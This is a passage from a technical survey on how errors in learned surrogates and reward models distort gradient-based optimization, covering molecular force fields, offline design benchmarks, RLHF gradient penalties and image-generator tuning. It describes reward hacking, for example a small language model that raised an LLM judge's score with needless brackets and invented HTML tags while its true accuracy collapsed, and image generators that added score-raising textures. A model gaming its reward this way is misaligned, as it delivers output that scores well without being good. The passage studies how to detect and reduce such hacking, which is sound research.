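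*SchNet* (Schütt et al., 2017) trained the same type of network on energies alone and on energies and forces together. The table gives the average errors for aspirin for each kind of training.

| Training data | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Force error (kcal/mol per ångström) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 arrangements, energies only | 4.20 | 23.5 |
| 1,000 arrangements, energies and forces | 0.37 | 1.35 |
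| 50,000 arrangements, energies only | 0.25 | 7.36 |
| 50,000 arrangements, energies and forces | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Trained on 50,000 energies, the network had an energy error well below the usual standard of 1 kcal/mol, but it predicted forces poorly. Adding forces to the training data halved the energy error and cut the force error by a factor of 22.

The extra numbers explain only part of the improvement from training on forces. Aspirin has 21 atoms, so each arrangement has one energy and 63 force components, and 1,000 arrangements supply 64,000 numbers. That is only slightly more than the 50,000 energies used to train the energy-only network. The network trained with forces had a somewhat larger energy error, but its force error was one fifth as large.

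Dividing the typical error in energy by the typical error in force gives a rough correlation length for the error. With 50,000 arrangements, this length is 0.03 ångströms for training on energies alone and 0.4 ångströms for training on energies and forces, so adding forces made the error much smoother as well as smaller. With 1,000 arrangements, the length for training on energies alone was 0.18 ångströms. More data therefore made the error smaller but also made it vary over shorter distances, as Stone's rates would suggest.

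### Gradients from differences between designs

In offline design, the dataset contains scores but no gradients. Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, first asked how much an error in the surrogate's gradient can cost. They compared m steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate U with m steps on the target V, from the same start and with the same step size η. Let L be the target's greatest steepness and M the greatest rate at which its gradient changes with distance. The final target values then differ by at most

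mηL(1 + ηM)^(m−1) max|∇W|.

One step from the same point separates the two climbers by η|∇W|. Each later step multiplies that separation by at most 1 + ηM, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Summing these effects over m steps gives the bound, which approaches Le^M max|∇W| as m grows if η = 1/m.

For the two sine waves, with V = sin x and W = 0.1 sin 100x, this limit is 27, which is useless because sin x only ranges from −1 to 1. If the error's slope never exceeded 0.01, the limit would be 0.027. So the bound shows that accurate enough gradients ensure a good climb, but it doesn't show that inaccurate ones do harm. It also depends on the error's largest slope over every point the climbers might visit, including points far from the data.

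The difference between two designs' scores equals the integral of the target's slope along the straight line between them. To reduce the proxy's gradient error without gradient data from the target, Hoang and colleagues train the proxy so that the integral of its slope along that line matches the score difference.

The surrogate's integral is simply U(x′) − U(x), so the loss for a pair of designs is

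[W(x′) − W(x)]².

Averaged over independent pairs, this loss is twice the variance of the error. An ordinary loss on values is the variance plus the square of the average error, so apart from the factor of two, the only difference is that the ordinary loss also penalizes a constant error. Hoang and colleagues prove that the gradients match exactly if the loss is zero for every pair of designs, but the values would then match too, up to a constant. They also argue that lowering the loss makes the error less steep, but a steeper error can have a lower loss. The average loss is 0.04 for an error of 0.2 sin x and only 0.01 for the much steeper 0.1 sin 100x.

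The actual algorithm departs from this exact loss in ways that may matter more. It sorts the designs into bins by score, draws one from each bin to form a path of rising scores, and compares consecutive designs on the path. It also adds an ordinary loss on values and estimates the integral from the surrogate's gradients at six evenly spaced points on the line between two designs.

This rough estimate penalizes fine-scale error that would mostly cancel out in the exact integral. In the running example, for two designs one unit apart, the error adds about 0.02 to the exact loss on average. It adds about 18 to the six-point estimate, because the short waves no longer cancel and the error's steep slopes enter the loss directly. Hoang and colleagues found that dividing the line into five intervals worked best in practice. A finer division would make the estimate more accurate but weaken this penalty.

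Hoang and colleagues measured gradient errors directly on a test function with four inputs. Gradient matching was no more accurate than ordinary regression when the training and test points came from the same normal distribution, but it was more accurate when the test points came from a narrower one. A narrower normal distribution with the same mean lies where the training points are densest, although Hoang and colleagues describe this as a test outside the range of the data.

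#### Results on design benchmarks

Hoang and colleagues then tested the method on six tasks involving robot bodies, a robot controller, superconductors and DNA sequences. Each method proposed 128 designs. The table gives the score of the best one, averaged over four runs, for gradient ascent on two surrogates. A score of 1 means the design is as good as the best one in a larger, hidden dataset.

| Task | Surrogate trained on values | Surrogate trained by gradient matching |
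|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.271 | 0.931 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.895 | 0.957 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 0.780 | 1.572 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 | 0.732 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA) | 0.954 | 0.977 |
| TF-Bind-10 (DNA) | 0.966 | 0.924 |

Gradient matching did better on all three robot tasks. On the other three, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

Among ten methods, gradient matching had the best average rank, 2.8, although it came first only on D'Kitty. CMA-ES was second with an average rank of 3.7, coming first on three tasks but last on D'Kitty. It is an evolution strategy, so short-range error should harm it less.

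These scores are only indirect evidence about gradients, since a surrogate can also improve by overrating fewer bad designs. Gradient matching took about 80 minutes in total, compared with 45 seconds for ordinary training and gradient ascent.

### Comparing close neighbours

Comparing two designs shows the error's slope only if they are closer together than the error's correlation length, as with heights on the hill map. In the running example, the error is hard to notice between designs 1 apart but dominates the difference between designs 0.01 apart.

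*Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares each point only with its nearest neighbours. Its loss is the average of |W(x′) − W(x)| over these pairs, where W is the proxy's error. For close neighbours, this difference is nearly the error's slope between them multiplied by their distance. The paper tests the loss on a simulated network of oscillators whose exact gradient can be calculated. With 1,000 training points, it reduced the relative error of the gradient by more than 27 percent for seven inputs and more than 20 percent for ten, compared with the same proxy network trained on values. The cosine between the estimated and exact gradients rose by more than 10 and 8 percent, respectively. Using more neighbours did not always improve the results.

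This is more direct evidence than a design score, because Momeni and colleagues changed only the loss and measured the gradients themselves. They also used the surrogate to tune an electronic amplifier with ten settings. The amplifier's quality score averaged 9.01 after 50 rounds, compared with 8.86 after 200 rounds with an ordinary surrogate. In an optical system with 3,600 settings, the remaining error after 200 rounds was 0.090, compared with 0.117 for the ordinary surrogate. But in both cases they retrained the surrogate every round on new measurements of the real system (here a simulator), which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

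Close neighbours become rare as the number of dimensions grows. On a line ten units long, 1,000 evenly spaced points are 0.01 apart, which is the correlation length of W. The same spacing in a ten-dimensional cube would take 10³⁰ points. In a 60-dimensional cube, with as many dimensions as the Ant task, the nearest of 10,000 random points is about 70 percent as far away as a typical one. Real designs often have closer neighbours because they vary mainly along a few directions, but then the differences between neighbours give information only about those directions.

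### Penalties on sensitivity

Other methods try to make the surrogate less erratic without estimating the target's gradient. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* adds random noise to the surrogate's parameters and defines sensitivity as the probability that its average prediction over the dataset changes by more than a set threshold. Training minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty on this probability, while a second process searches for the noise that maximizes it. The penalty improved a range of existing optimizers.

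Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, limit how much a small change in the parameters can change the average prediction. To first order, the largest possible change is the size of the parameter change multiplied by the length of the average prediction's gradient with respect to the parameters, so they keep that length below a threshold during training. The largest improvement they report is 9.6 percent.

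Dao and colleagues penalize the gradient of the average prediction with respect to the surrogate's parameters φ, whereas gradient ascent follows the gradient of the prediction with respect to the design x. The two can be unrelated. For a linear surrogate U(x) = φ·x, the gradient with respect to x is φ, while the gradient of the average prediction with respect to φ is the average design in the dataset, which training cannot change. The penalty would therefore have no effect on the slope that the optimizer follows. In a neural network the two gradients share factors, so the penalty may make the surrogate smoother. But the parameter gradients at different designs can also cancel in the average, which would leave steep slopes unpenalized.

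Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search*, leave the surrogate unchanged and correct the gradient steps. A learned rule multiplies each component of the surrogate's gradient by its own factor, which can be negative to reverse a component that points the wrong way. They train the rule by reinforcement learning on random sequences of the better designs in the dataset, with the change in score as the reward. The method did better than earlier ones on many of the benchmark tasks. These scores, too, only show how the objective changes over the distances between recorded designs.

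### Synthetic functions for small datasets

Gradient matching works poorly when there are few designs to compare. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, supplement the data with made-up functions that resemble the target:

1. Fit several Gaussian processes to the data. These are Gaussian random fields used as models of an unknown function, and each has a slightly different variance and correlation length.
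2. Take the average function that each one predicts, and run gradient ascent and descent on it from the recorded designs. This produces paths from low to high scores.
3. Train one surrogate by gradient matching on all these paths. The aim of this stage, called meta-learning, is to find starting parameters from which a single training step gives a good fit to any one of the functions.
4. Train the surrogate further on the real data, then climb it.

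Fadhel and colleagues tested this on six tasks, using only the scores of the worst 1 percent of designs. Their method came first on four tasks and second on the other two, for an average rank of 1.33 among ten methods. Gradient matching without synthetic functions had an average rank of 6.92, worse than plain gradient ascent's 5.17. It beat plain ascent on the two robot tasks but did much worse on the four DNA and RNA tasks. On those four, its average scores were identical to those of a variant trained on the synthetic functions without meta-learning, and they barely varied between runs, which suggests that the search hardly moved from its starting designs.

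A few poor designs contain almost no information about the target's fine structure, so assumptions about that structure have to come from the synthetic functions. Each Gaussian process has a correlation length, and the surrogate learns gradients that vary over similar distances. If the real target varies over much shorter distances, these gradients will be too smooth.

Fadhel and colleagues found that changing the kernel or its correlation length made little difference compared with the overall improvement. That is true for Ant, where the scores ranged from 0.916 to 0.960. But for D'Kitty, one alternative correlation length gave 0.871 and a Matérn kernel gave 0.898, both below the 0.912 that gradient matching achieved without synthetic functions.

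### Cost, noise and distance from the data

Without a formula or a differentiable simulator, one can estimate a gradient by changing each coordinate slightly and measuring the target again. This takes n + 1 measurements for n coordinates. The Hopper controller has 5,126 parameters, so a single gradient would require 5,127 simulations.

Measurement noise makes such estimates worse. If two readings a distance h apart have independent errors of standard deviation τ, the slope estimated from them has an error of standard deviation √2·τ/h, as in the glacier calculation. With τ = 0.01 and h = 0.01, that is 1.4, which is more than the typical slope of the target in the running example. Increasing h to 0.1 reduces the error to 0.14, but the estimate then averages over any structure finer than 0.1.

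Noisy gradients can also add fine-scale error to the proxy. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that no smooth function can closely match one function's values and a different function's slopes everywhere. But a flexible network can match both at a finite set of points by adding a short bump wherever the measured slope is inconsistent with the values.

Even exact gradients describe the target only near the training points. Further away, an optimizer can pass the target's peak and keep climbing the proxy, as it did on the straight line fitted to V = x − x²/2. A ReLU network can fail in the same way because it may extrapolate linearly beyond its training data.

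Training on points along the optimizer's path can prevent this. Remme and Hamprecht could do so because they knew the ground state of every training molecule, and Momeni and colleagues because they measured the real system as they went. In offline design, there is no way to check the gradient at a new point, so even a surrogate with accurate gradients near the data is reliable only for short climbs.

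## Reward models in language-model training

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers in place of human judges. To train one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and fit the network U to give preferred answers higher scores. They usually assume, following the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, that people prefer answer x to answer x′ with probability g(V(x) − V(x′)), where V is the true reward and g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of −ln g(U(preferred) − U(other)), which is 0.69 for a network that scores every answer the same. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so an error shared by all of them does no harm.

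The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards. This optimizes a proxy, but they usually don't calculate the slope of U with respect to the answer.

### Two gradients

The gradient in the preceding formulas is ∇U(x), which describes how the proxy changes when the output x changes slightly. A language model samples its answers, giving each answer x a probability p(x) that depends on the model's parameters θ. Developers want to raise the average reward J(θ) = Σ p(x)U(x). Its gradient with respect to θ is

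∇J = Σ U(x)∇p(x) = E[U(x)∇ln p(x)].

The policy gradient uses the reward only as a weight, as *Learning to Present* (2026) points out, so the method works even if the reward function U is not differentiable. In practice, developers sample several answers to a prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and train the model to make the answers with positive results more likely.

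The simplest case shows how much this changes. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each possible answer, and p(x) is proportional to the exponential of that score. The derivative of J with respect to the score of x is then

p(x)[U(x) − J].

If all the answers are equally likely, the policy gradient is a list of the rewards' deviations from their average, divided by the number of answers. The cosine between the policy gradients for U and V therefore equals the correlation between the values of U and V over those answers. The gradient correlation does not affect this cosine.

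But the correlation is computed over the answers the model gives to one prompt, and those may be very similar. If they all lie a distance h apart, the correlation pooled over many prompts is ρ(h), the correlation between changes in U and changes in V. In the running example, it falls towards 0.10 as the answers become more alike. Short-range error can therefore distort a policy gradient once the model's answers differ only slightly.

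For outputs that are lists of numbers, the connection with smoothing is exact. If the model adds Gaussian noise of width b to an average output, J is the smoothed proxy U_b at that average, and the policy gradient estimates the slope of U_b in the same way as an evolution strategy. The smoothing weakens if training makes the outputs less varied.

There is no simple way to measure the distance between two pieces of text. Inserting "not" into a sentence adds only three letters but can reverse its meaning, while two paraphrases may share hardly any words. The correlation length of a reward model's error therefore depends on the chosen measure of distance between answers.

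### Flat maxima and accurate rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose steering training towards answers that the reward model scores accurately. Ideally they would penalize the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the language model's current answers, but measuring it would require new human comparisons throughout training. They penalize the length of the policy gradient instead, and maximize

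J(θ) − γ|∇J(θ)|²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their argument for this substitution has three steps. The first is the known result that penalizing the gradient favours flat maxima, where J falls only slightly when the parameters change.

In the second step, the output is a list of numbers with Gaussian noise Z added. Suppose that moving the average output by up to D lowers the expected proxy reward by at most a, and that the proxy's gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then the proxy's slope at the average output is at most

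a/D + MD/2 + M·E|Z|.

The first two terms have the same form as the bound from the Landau–Kolmogorov argument, and the third accounts for the noise. If the slope is limited, two nearby outputs can have very different proxy rewards only when at least one of them lies far from the average, which is rare.

The third step assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Consider two outputs at most δ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is greater than Lδ. The true reward cannot differ that much, so the error must account for the rest. If a share P of the sampled pairs are like this, the Bradley–Terry loss exceeds its minimum by at least

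2[g(K) − g(Lδ)]²P.

With K = 1 and Lδ = 0.1, this is 0.085P.

The proof removes only one source of error, so a proxy with no such pairs can still be wrong everywhere. Its second step is weakest for errors with very short correlation lengths. In the running example, the proxy's second derivative is typically about 1,700, so with noise of width 0.1 the term M·E|Z| is at least about 140, while the proxy's typical slope is only 10. The bound is useful only if the noise is narrower than the error's correlation length.

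#### Resetting the reference

The standard protection against overoptimizing a reward model is a penalty on the KL divergence between the current model and a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. The divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the current model's answers, where p is an answer's probability under the current model and q is its probability under the reference model. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to those that developers used to train the reward model.

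Ackermann and colleagues first studied a variant that replaces the reference with the current model about every 200 steps. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. In each period between resets, the gradient of a billion-parameter model grew, then shrank after the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, random changes to the parameters reduced the reward less, and the training reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the current answers fell.

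With resets, this model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent when the reference model was fixed. Two of the other three models also improved, and the remaining one was practically unchanged. In theory, a weaker KL penalty should lead to the same final model. It reached a similar proxy reward but a lower true reward. The result therefore depends on the path training takes as well as the optimum it is heading for. These observations don't show that the smaller gradient caused the improvement, because everything measured changed together during training.

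#### Penalizing the gradient directly

To apply their penalty, Ackermann and colleagues calculate the policy gradient, move the parameters a short distance along it, and recalculate it from the same answers. The difference shows how the squared length of the gradient is changing. In one experiment this raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

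They tested the penalty on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later judged the results against reference answers. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reward came either from fixed rules that check the answer and its format, or from the format rules and a small language model that saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and the percentage of correct answers for GSM8K.

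| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K with rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K with rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
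| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty gave the best result in every row. Its advantage was largest with the judge, which was the easiest reward to exploit. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to raise the judge's score by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, and its gradient grew as its true accuracy collapsed.

The penalty also helped where the reward had no obvious fine-scale flaw. On MATH, a set of harder problems scored by rules, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 57.6 percent with the penalty and to 54.8 percent without it. On the hardest group of questions, accuracy in the unpenalized run rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps and then fell to 14.3 percent, while the penalized run reached 16.2 percent. The penalty probably also stabilizes training in other ways, because a model that neglects hard questions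 is not exploiting a steep error in the reward.

Ackermann and colleagues tuned both the gradient penalty and the KL penalty for AlpacaFarm, but reused conservative settings for the mathematics tasks. When they repeated the AlpacaFarm experiment with three separately trained reward models, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, but resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty with the most accurate reward model. The results also depend on how the gradient penalty is implemented. Strictly, the second gradient requires new answers from the disturbed model, but on the Reddit task, the best win rate was 58.4 percent with reused answers and 53.0 percent with new ones, in a single run per setting.

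The most direct evidence for their account comes from another run on the Reddit task. A strong gradient penalty lowered the reward model's loss on the language model's current answers below its starting value, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did. The language model had apparently moved from its initial answers to ones that the reward model ranked more accurately.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their work. Their proof needs continuous outputs, Gaussian noise and a measure of distance, which they suggest could come from a language model's internal representations of text. The assumption that the true reward changes slowly is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit makes an answer wrong. The penalty may also favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. They did not observe this, but they warn that a small gradient would be misleading there.

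### Errors at different stages of training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how single errors in the reward affect a policy gradient. In the simplest case, with one prompt and one adjustable score per answer, each answer's score changes at the rate p(x)[U(x) − J], where p(x) is the answer's probability, U(x) is its proxy reward, and J is the current average proxy reward. The effect of an error therefore depends on its size, on how likely the answer is, and on whether the answer's proxy reward is above the average.

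Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.01, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and many bad answers with a reward of −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward is −0.62. With a perfectly accurate proxy, the score of the mediocre answer rises at a rate of 0.284 and that of the best answer at 0.016, so the mediocre answer comes to dominate and the best answer's probability falls at first. Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, an error of 1.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The error helps the best answer, whose score now rises at 0.020 while the mediocre answer's score falls slightly.

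Shang and colleagues prove that errors in the reward can help training by an arbitrarily large amount. If the best answer starts with a small enough probability, training on the true reward stays stuck near the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time, while training on the erroneous reward goes straight to the best one. They call such errors beneficial. Other errors are benign, such as a wrong reward that stays below the initial average, because the answer loses probability anyway. An error is harmful if it gives a bad answer the highest reward, or a reward just high enough to attract probability early on.

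The effect of the same error can also change during training. In the example above, if the proxy gives a bad answer a reward of 0, that answer gains probability while the average reward is −0.62 and loses it once the average rises above 0.

A reward model's errors on very unlikely answers have little effect early in training. Shang and colleagues prove that the trained model stays close to the one that training on the true reward would produce, but only if the probability of those answers is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. In their formula, with feature lists of length 1, the limit becomes 22,000 times smaller when training time goes from one unit to two, so the guarantee is of little use for long training runs.

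In a more general version, each answer has a list of features, and raising the score of one answer also raises the scores of answers with similar features. Each reward therefore affects similar answers too, so errors that change sign among them partly cancel. The language model being trained then determines the relevant distance between answers, so the same reward model's error could have a short correlation length for one language model and a long one for another.

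Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the improvement with a separate reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. The usual test of a reward model is how often it ranks a preferred answer above the alternatives. They changed it to ignore mistakes among answers that score below the language model's average. The new measure usually predicted improvement better, but its rank correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Testing rewards on fixed answers therefore predicts the result of training poorly, though the experiment does not link this to short-range error.

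Their theory also gives a concrete example of a flat but wrong region. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the policy gradient almost vanishes, whether that answer is the best or mediocre. A small gradient can mean that the model has stopped varying its answers, so a penalty on the gradient's length does not distinguish a model that has settled on the best answer from one that has settled on a mediocre one.

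### Image generators that follow the reward's slope

Developers of image generators sometimes use the output gradient. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps, and a reward model scores the result. Both are neural networks, so developers can calculate the gradient of the reward with respect to the pixels, ∇U(x), and pass it back to the generator's parameters. If B is the matrix of derivatives of the picture x with respect to those parameters, the update follows Bᵀ∇U(x). The formula for gradient correlation applies here to ∇U(x), although the generator can make only some of the pixel changes that this gradient indicates.

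The same parameters produce every picture, so if the error's gradient pointed in a different direction for each one, its contributions would partly cancel when averaged during training. A flaw that rewards the same change in many pictures would not cancel out, which may be why the reported artefacts are often repeated textures.

*Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) compares two ways of tuning a two-step image generator with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Passing the reward's gradient back through only the last step left the content unchanged but added red shadows and patchy textures that raised the score. Passing it back through both steps made the generator colour everything red. CLIP therefore had a coarse flaw as well as fine ones, and smoothing the reward would not remove the coarse one.

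Such tuning can reduce quality on other measures. In *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), it lowered a four-step generator's score from 0.73 to 0.62 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for. An alternative that trains a network to adjust the starting noise raised the score to 0.77.

#### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured how steep the reward model HPSv2 was while they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on it. They took a small step of fixed length against the gradient and measured the drop in reward, which is approximately the gradient's length times the step's length. This steepness had a correlation of −0.80 with scores from a second reward model, PickScore, and −0.67 with scores from a third, ImageReward. However, the correlations may arise simply because steepness and quality both changed over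 time, and the measure covers the slope of the whole proxy, not just of its error.

The remedy is better evidence because it changes the gradient. Each update takes the gradient at a slightly worse picture, reached by one short step that lowers the reward, and also perturbs the generator's parameters in the direction that lowers the reward. The table gives average scores for AlignProp, an existing tuning method, on the HPSv2 test prompts.

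| | HPSv2 (used in training) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary tuning raised the training reward but lowered PickScore. With flattening, all three scores improved, and the training reward rose most. This would be expected if the proxy is bumpy, since smoothing lets the optimizer climb past small false peaks and reach higher proxy values. But the other two scores also come from learned models, which may share errors with HPSv2. Kim and Sim also describe their test with 17 human judges as too small to be conclusive.

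Another approach does not differentiate the reward. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, generate two similar pictures from the same starting noise and train the generator to move towards the one with the higher reward, in proportion to the difference. They show that the average update approximately follows the gradient of a smoothed reward. The two pictures differ in details such as the position of objects, so the method compares rewards over a much longer distance than a derivative does.

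McAllister and colleagues also replaced these differences with the reward model's exact gradient and left the rest of the method unchanged. The best prompt-matching score fell only from 84.25 to 83.73. When they also backpropagated the exact gradient through all the sampling steps, the score fell to 68.78. This suggests that, at least for this reward and this measure, the reward model's gradient is not the main problem in direct tuning, and that backpropagating through the generator can do more harm. However, the prompt-matching score may miss fine textures.

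#### Artefacts under policy gradients

Fine-grained artefacts also occur when training doesn't use the reward's slope. McAllister and colleagues trained the same generator with Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, and after long training it produced grid-like patterns that came and went. They attribute such side effects to noise in the method's updates, most of which is unrelated to the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds unrealistic artefacts with every type of reward it studies, and reduces them by adding a second reward that penalizes artefacts.

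Similar outputs may be part of the explanation. Many policy-gradient methods divide the rewards for each prompt's group of outputs by their standard deviation. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), common reward models give nearly equal scores to pictures made from the same prompt, so this division magnifies tiny, spurious differences. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same effect. If the pictures are equally good and the error differs by only 0.01 between them, the division gives that difference as much influence as a real difference of 1 would have in a more varied group. The correlation between proxy and target within the group then matters, and short-range error lowers it most. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of the algorithm without this division.

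Another remedy is to restrict the search to coarse changes. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) use a gradient-free evolutionary method to adjust only the low-frequency part of a generator's starting noise. They argue that this blocks the barely visible high-frequency changes that gradient methods exploit. Like the projection Snyder and colleagues used for electron densities, this restriction also rules out any improvements in the excluded directions.

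A fine texture, like the oscillations in the derivative of Snyder and colleagues' functional, does not by itself show that the error has a short correlation length. A reward model could overrate a texture consistently, giving more reward as the texture gets stronger. That error would vary smoothly with the texture's strength, and averaging over nearby pictures would not remove it.

### Measuring the scale of the error

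None of these studies measured the correlation length of a reward model's error, or the correlation between the model's gradient and that of a better reward model. Kim and Sim's steepness is the closest measurement.

An older experiment, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), varied the scale of the optimizer's actions instead. It trained simulated cars on a flawed reward and rounded their accelerations to multiples of a fixed amount. Finer rounding left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. Fine structure in the proxy's error could produce this result. But the proxies left out or misweighted part of the goal, so finer control may simply have given the cars more ways to do worse on that part.

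For pictures, existing tools can measure proxy error directly, using a second, more trustworthy reward model as the reference, scaled to the same units. The difference between the two rewards, W, is calculated on pairs of pictures a distance h apart. Half the average squared change in W estimates K(0) − K(h), which for a squared-exponential kernel reaches 39 percent of its final value at one correlation length. The cosine between the two models' pixel gradients is also calculated at each picture. Both measurements should be repeated for changes that the generator can make, since steep error in other directions would do no harm.

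For text, one could collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ranging from light paraphrases to completely different replies, and calculate the correlation between the two models' reward differences at each level of similarity. If short-range error matters, the correlation should fall as the answers become more alike. Repeating this with several similarity measures would show how much the result depends on the measure.

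The policy gradient allows a test that needs no distance at all. One samples two separate batches of answers from the language model and calculates the policy gradient for each reward model on each batch. Write g_U and g_V for the gradients from the first batch and h_U and h_V for those from the second. The cosine between the true policy gradients is then approximately

(g_U · h_V)/√((g_U · h_U)(g_V · h_V)).

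The gradients being multiplied should come from different batches, because gradients from the same answers share sampling noise and would seem to agree more than they do. With large enough batches, one could repeat the calculation throughout training to see whether the two rewards begin to disagree as the answers become more similar. Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiment already includes what this requires, which is a trained reward model, a larger one that defines the true reward, and a language model saved at many stages of training.

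In that experiment, the reference model is correct by definition. With real preferences, it would have its own errors, as in the comparisons between image classifiers. Human comparisons of closely matched answers would avoid mistakes that the two models share, but people often disagree about such pairs, so each pair would need many judgements.
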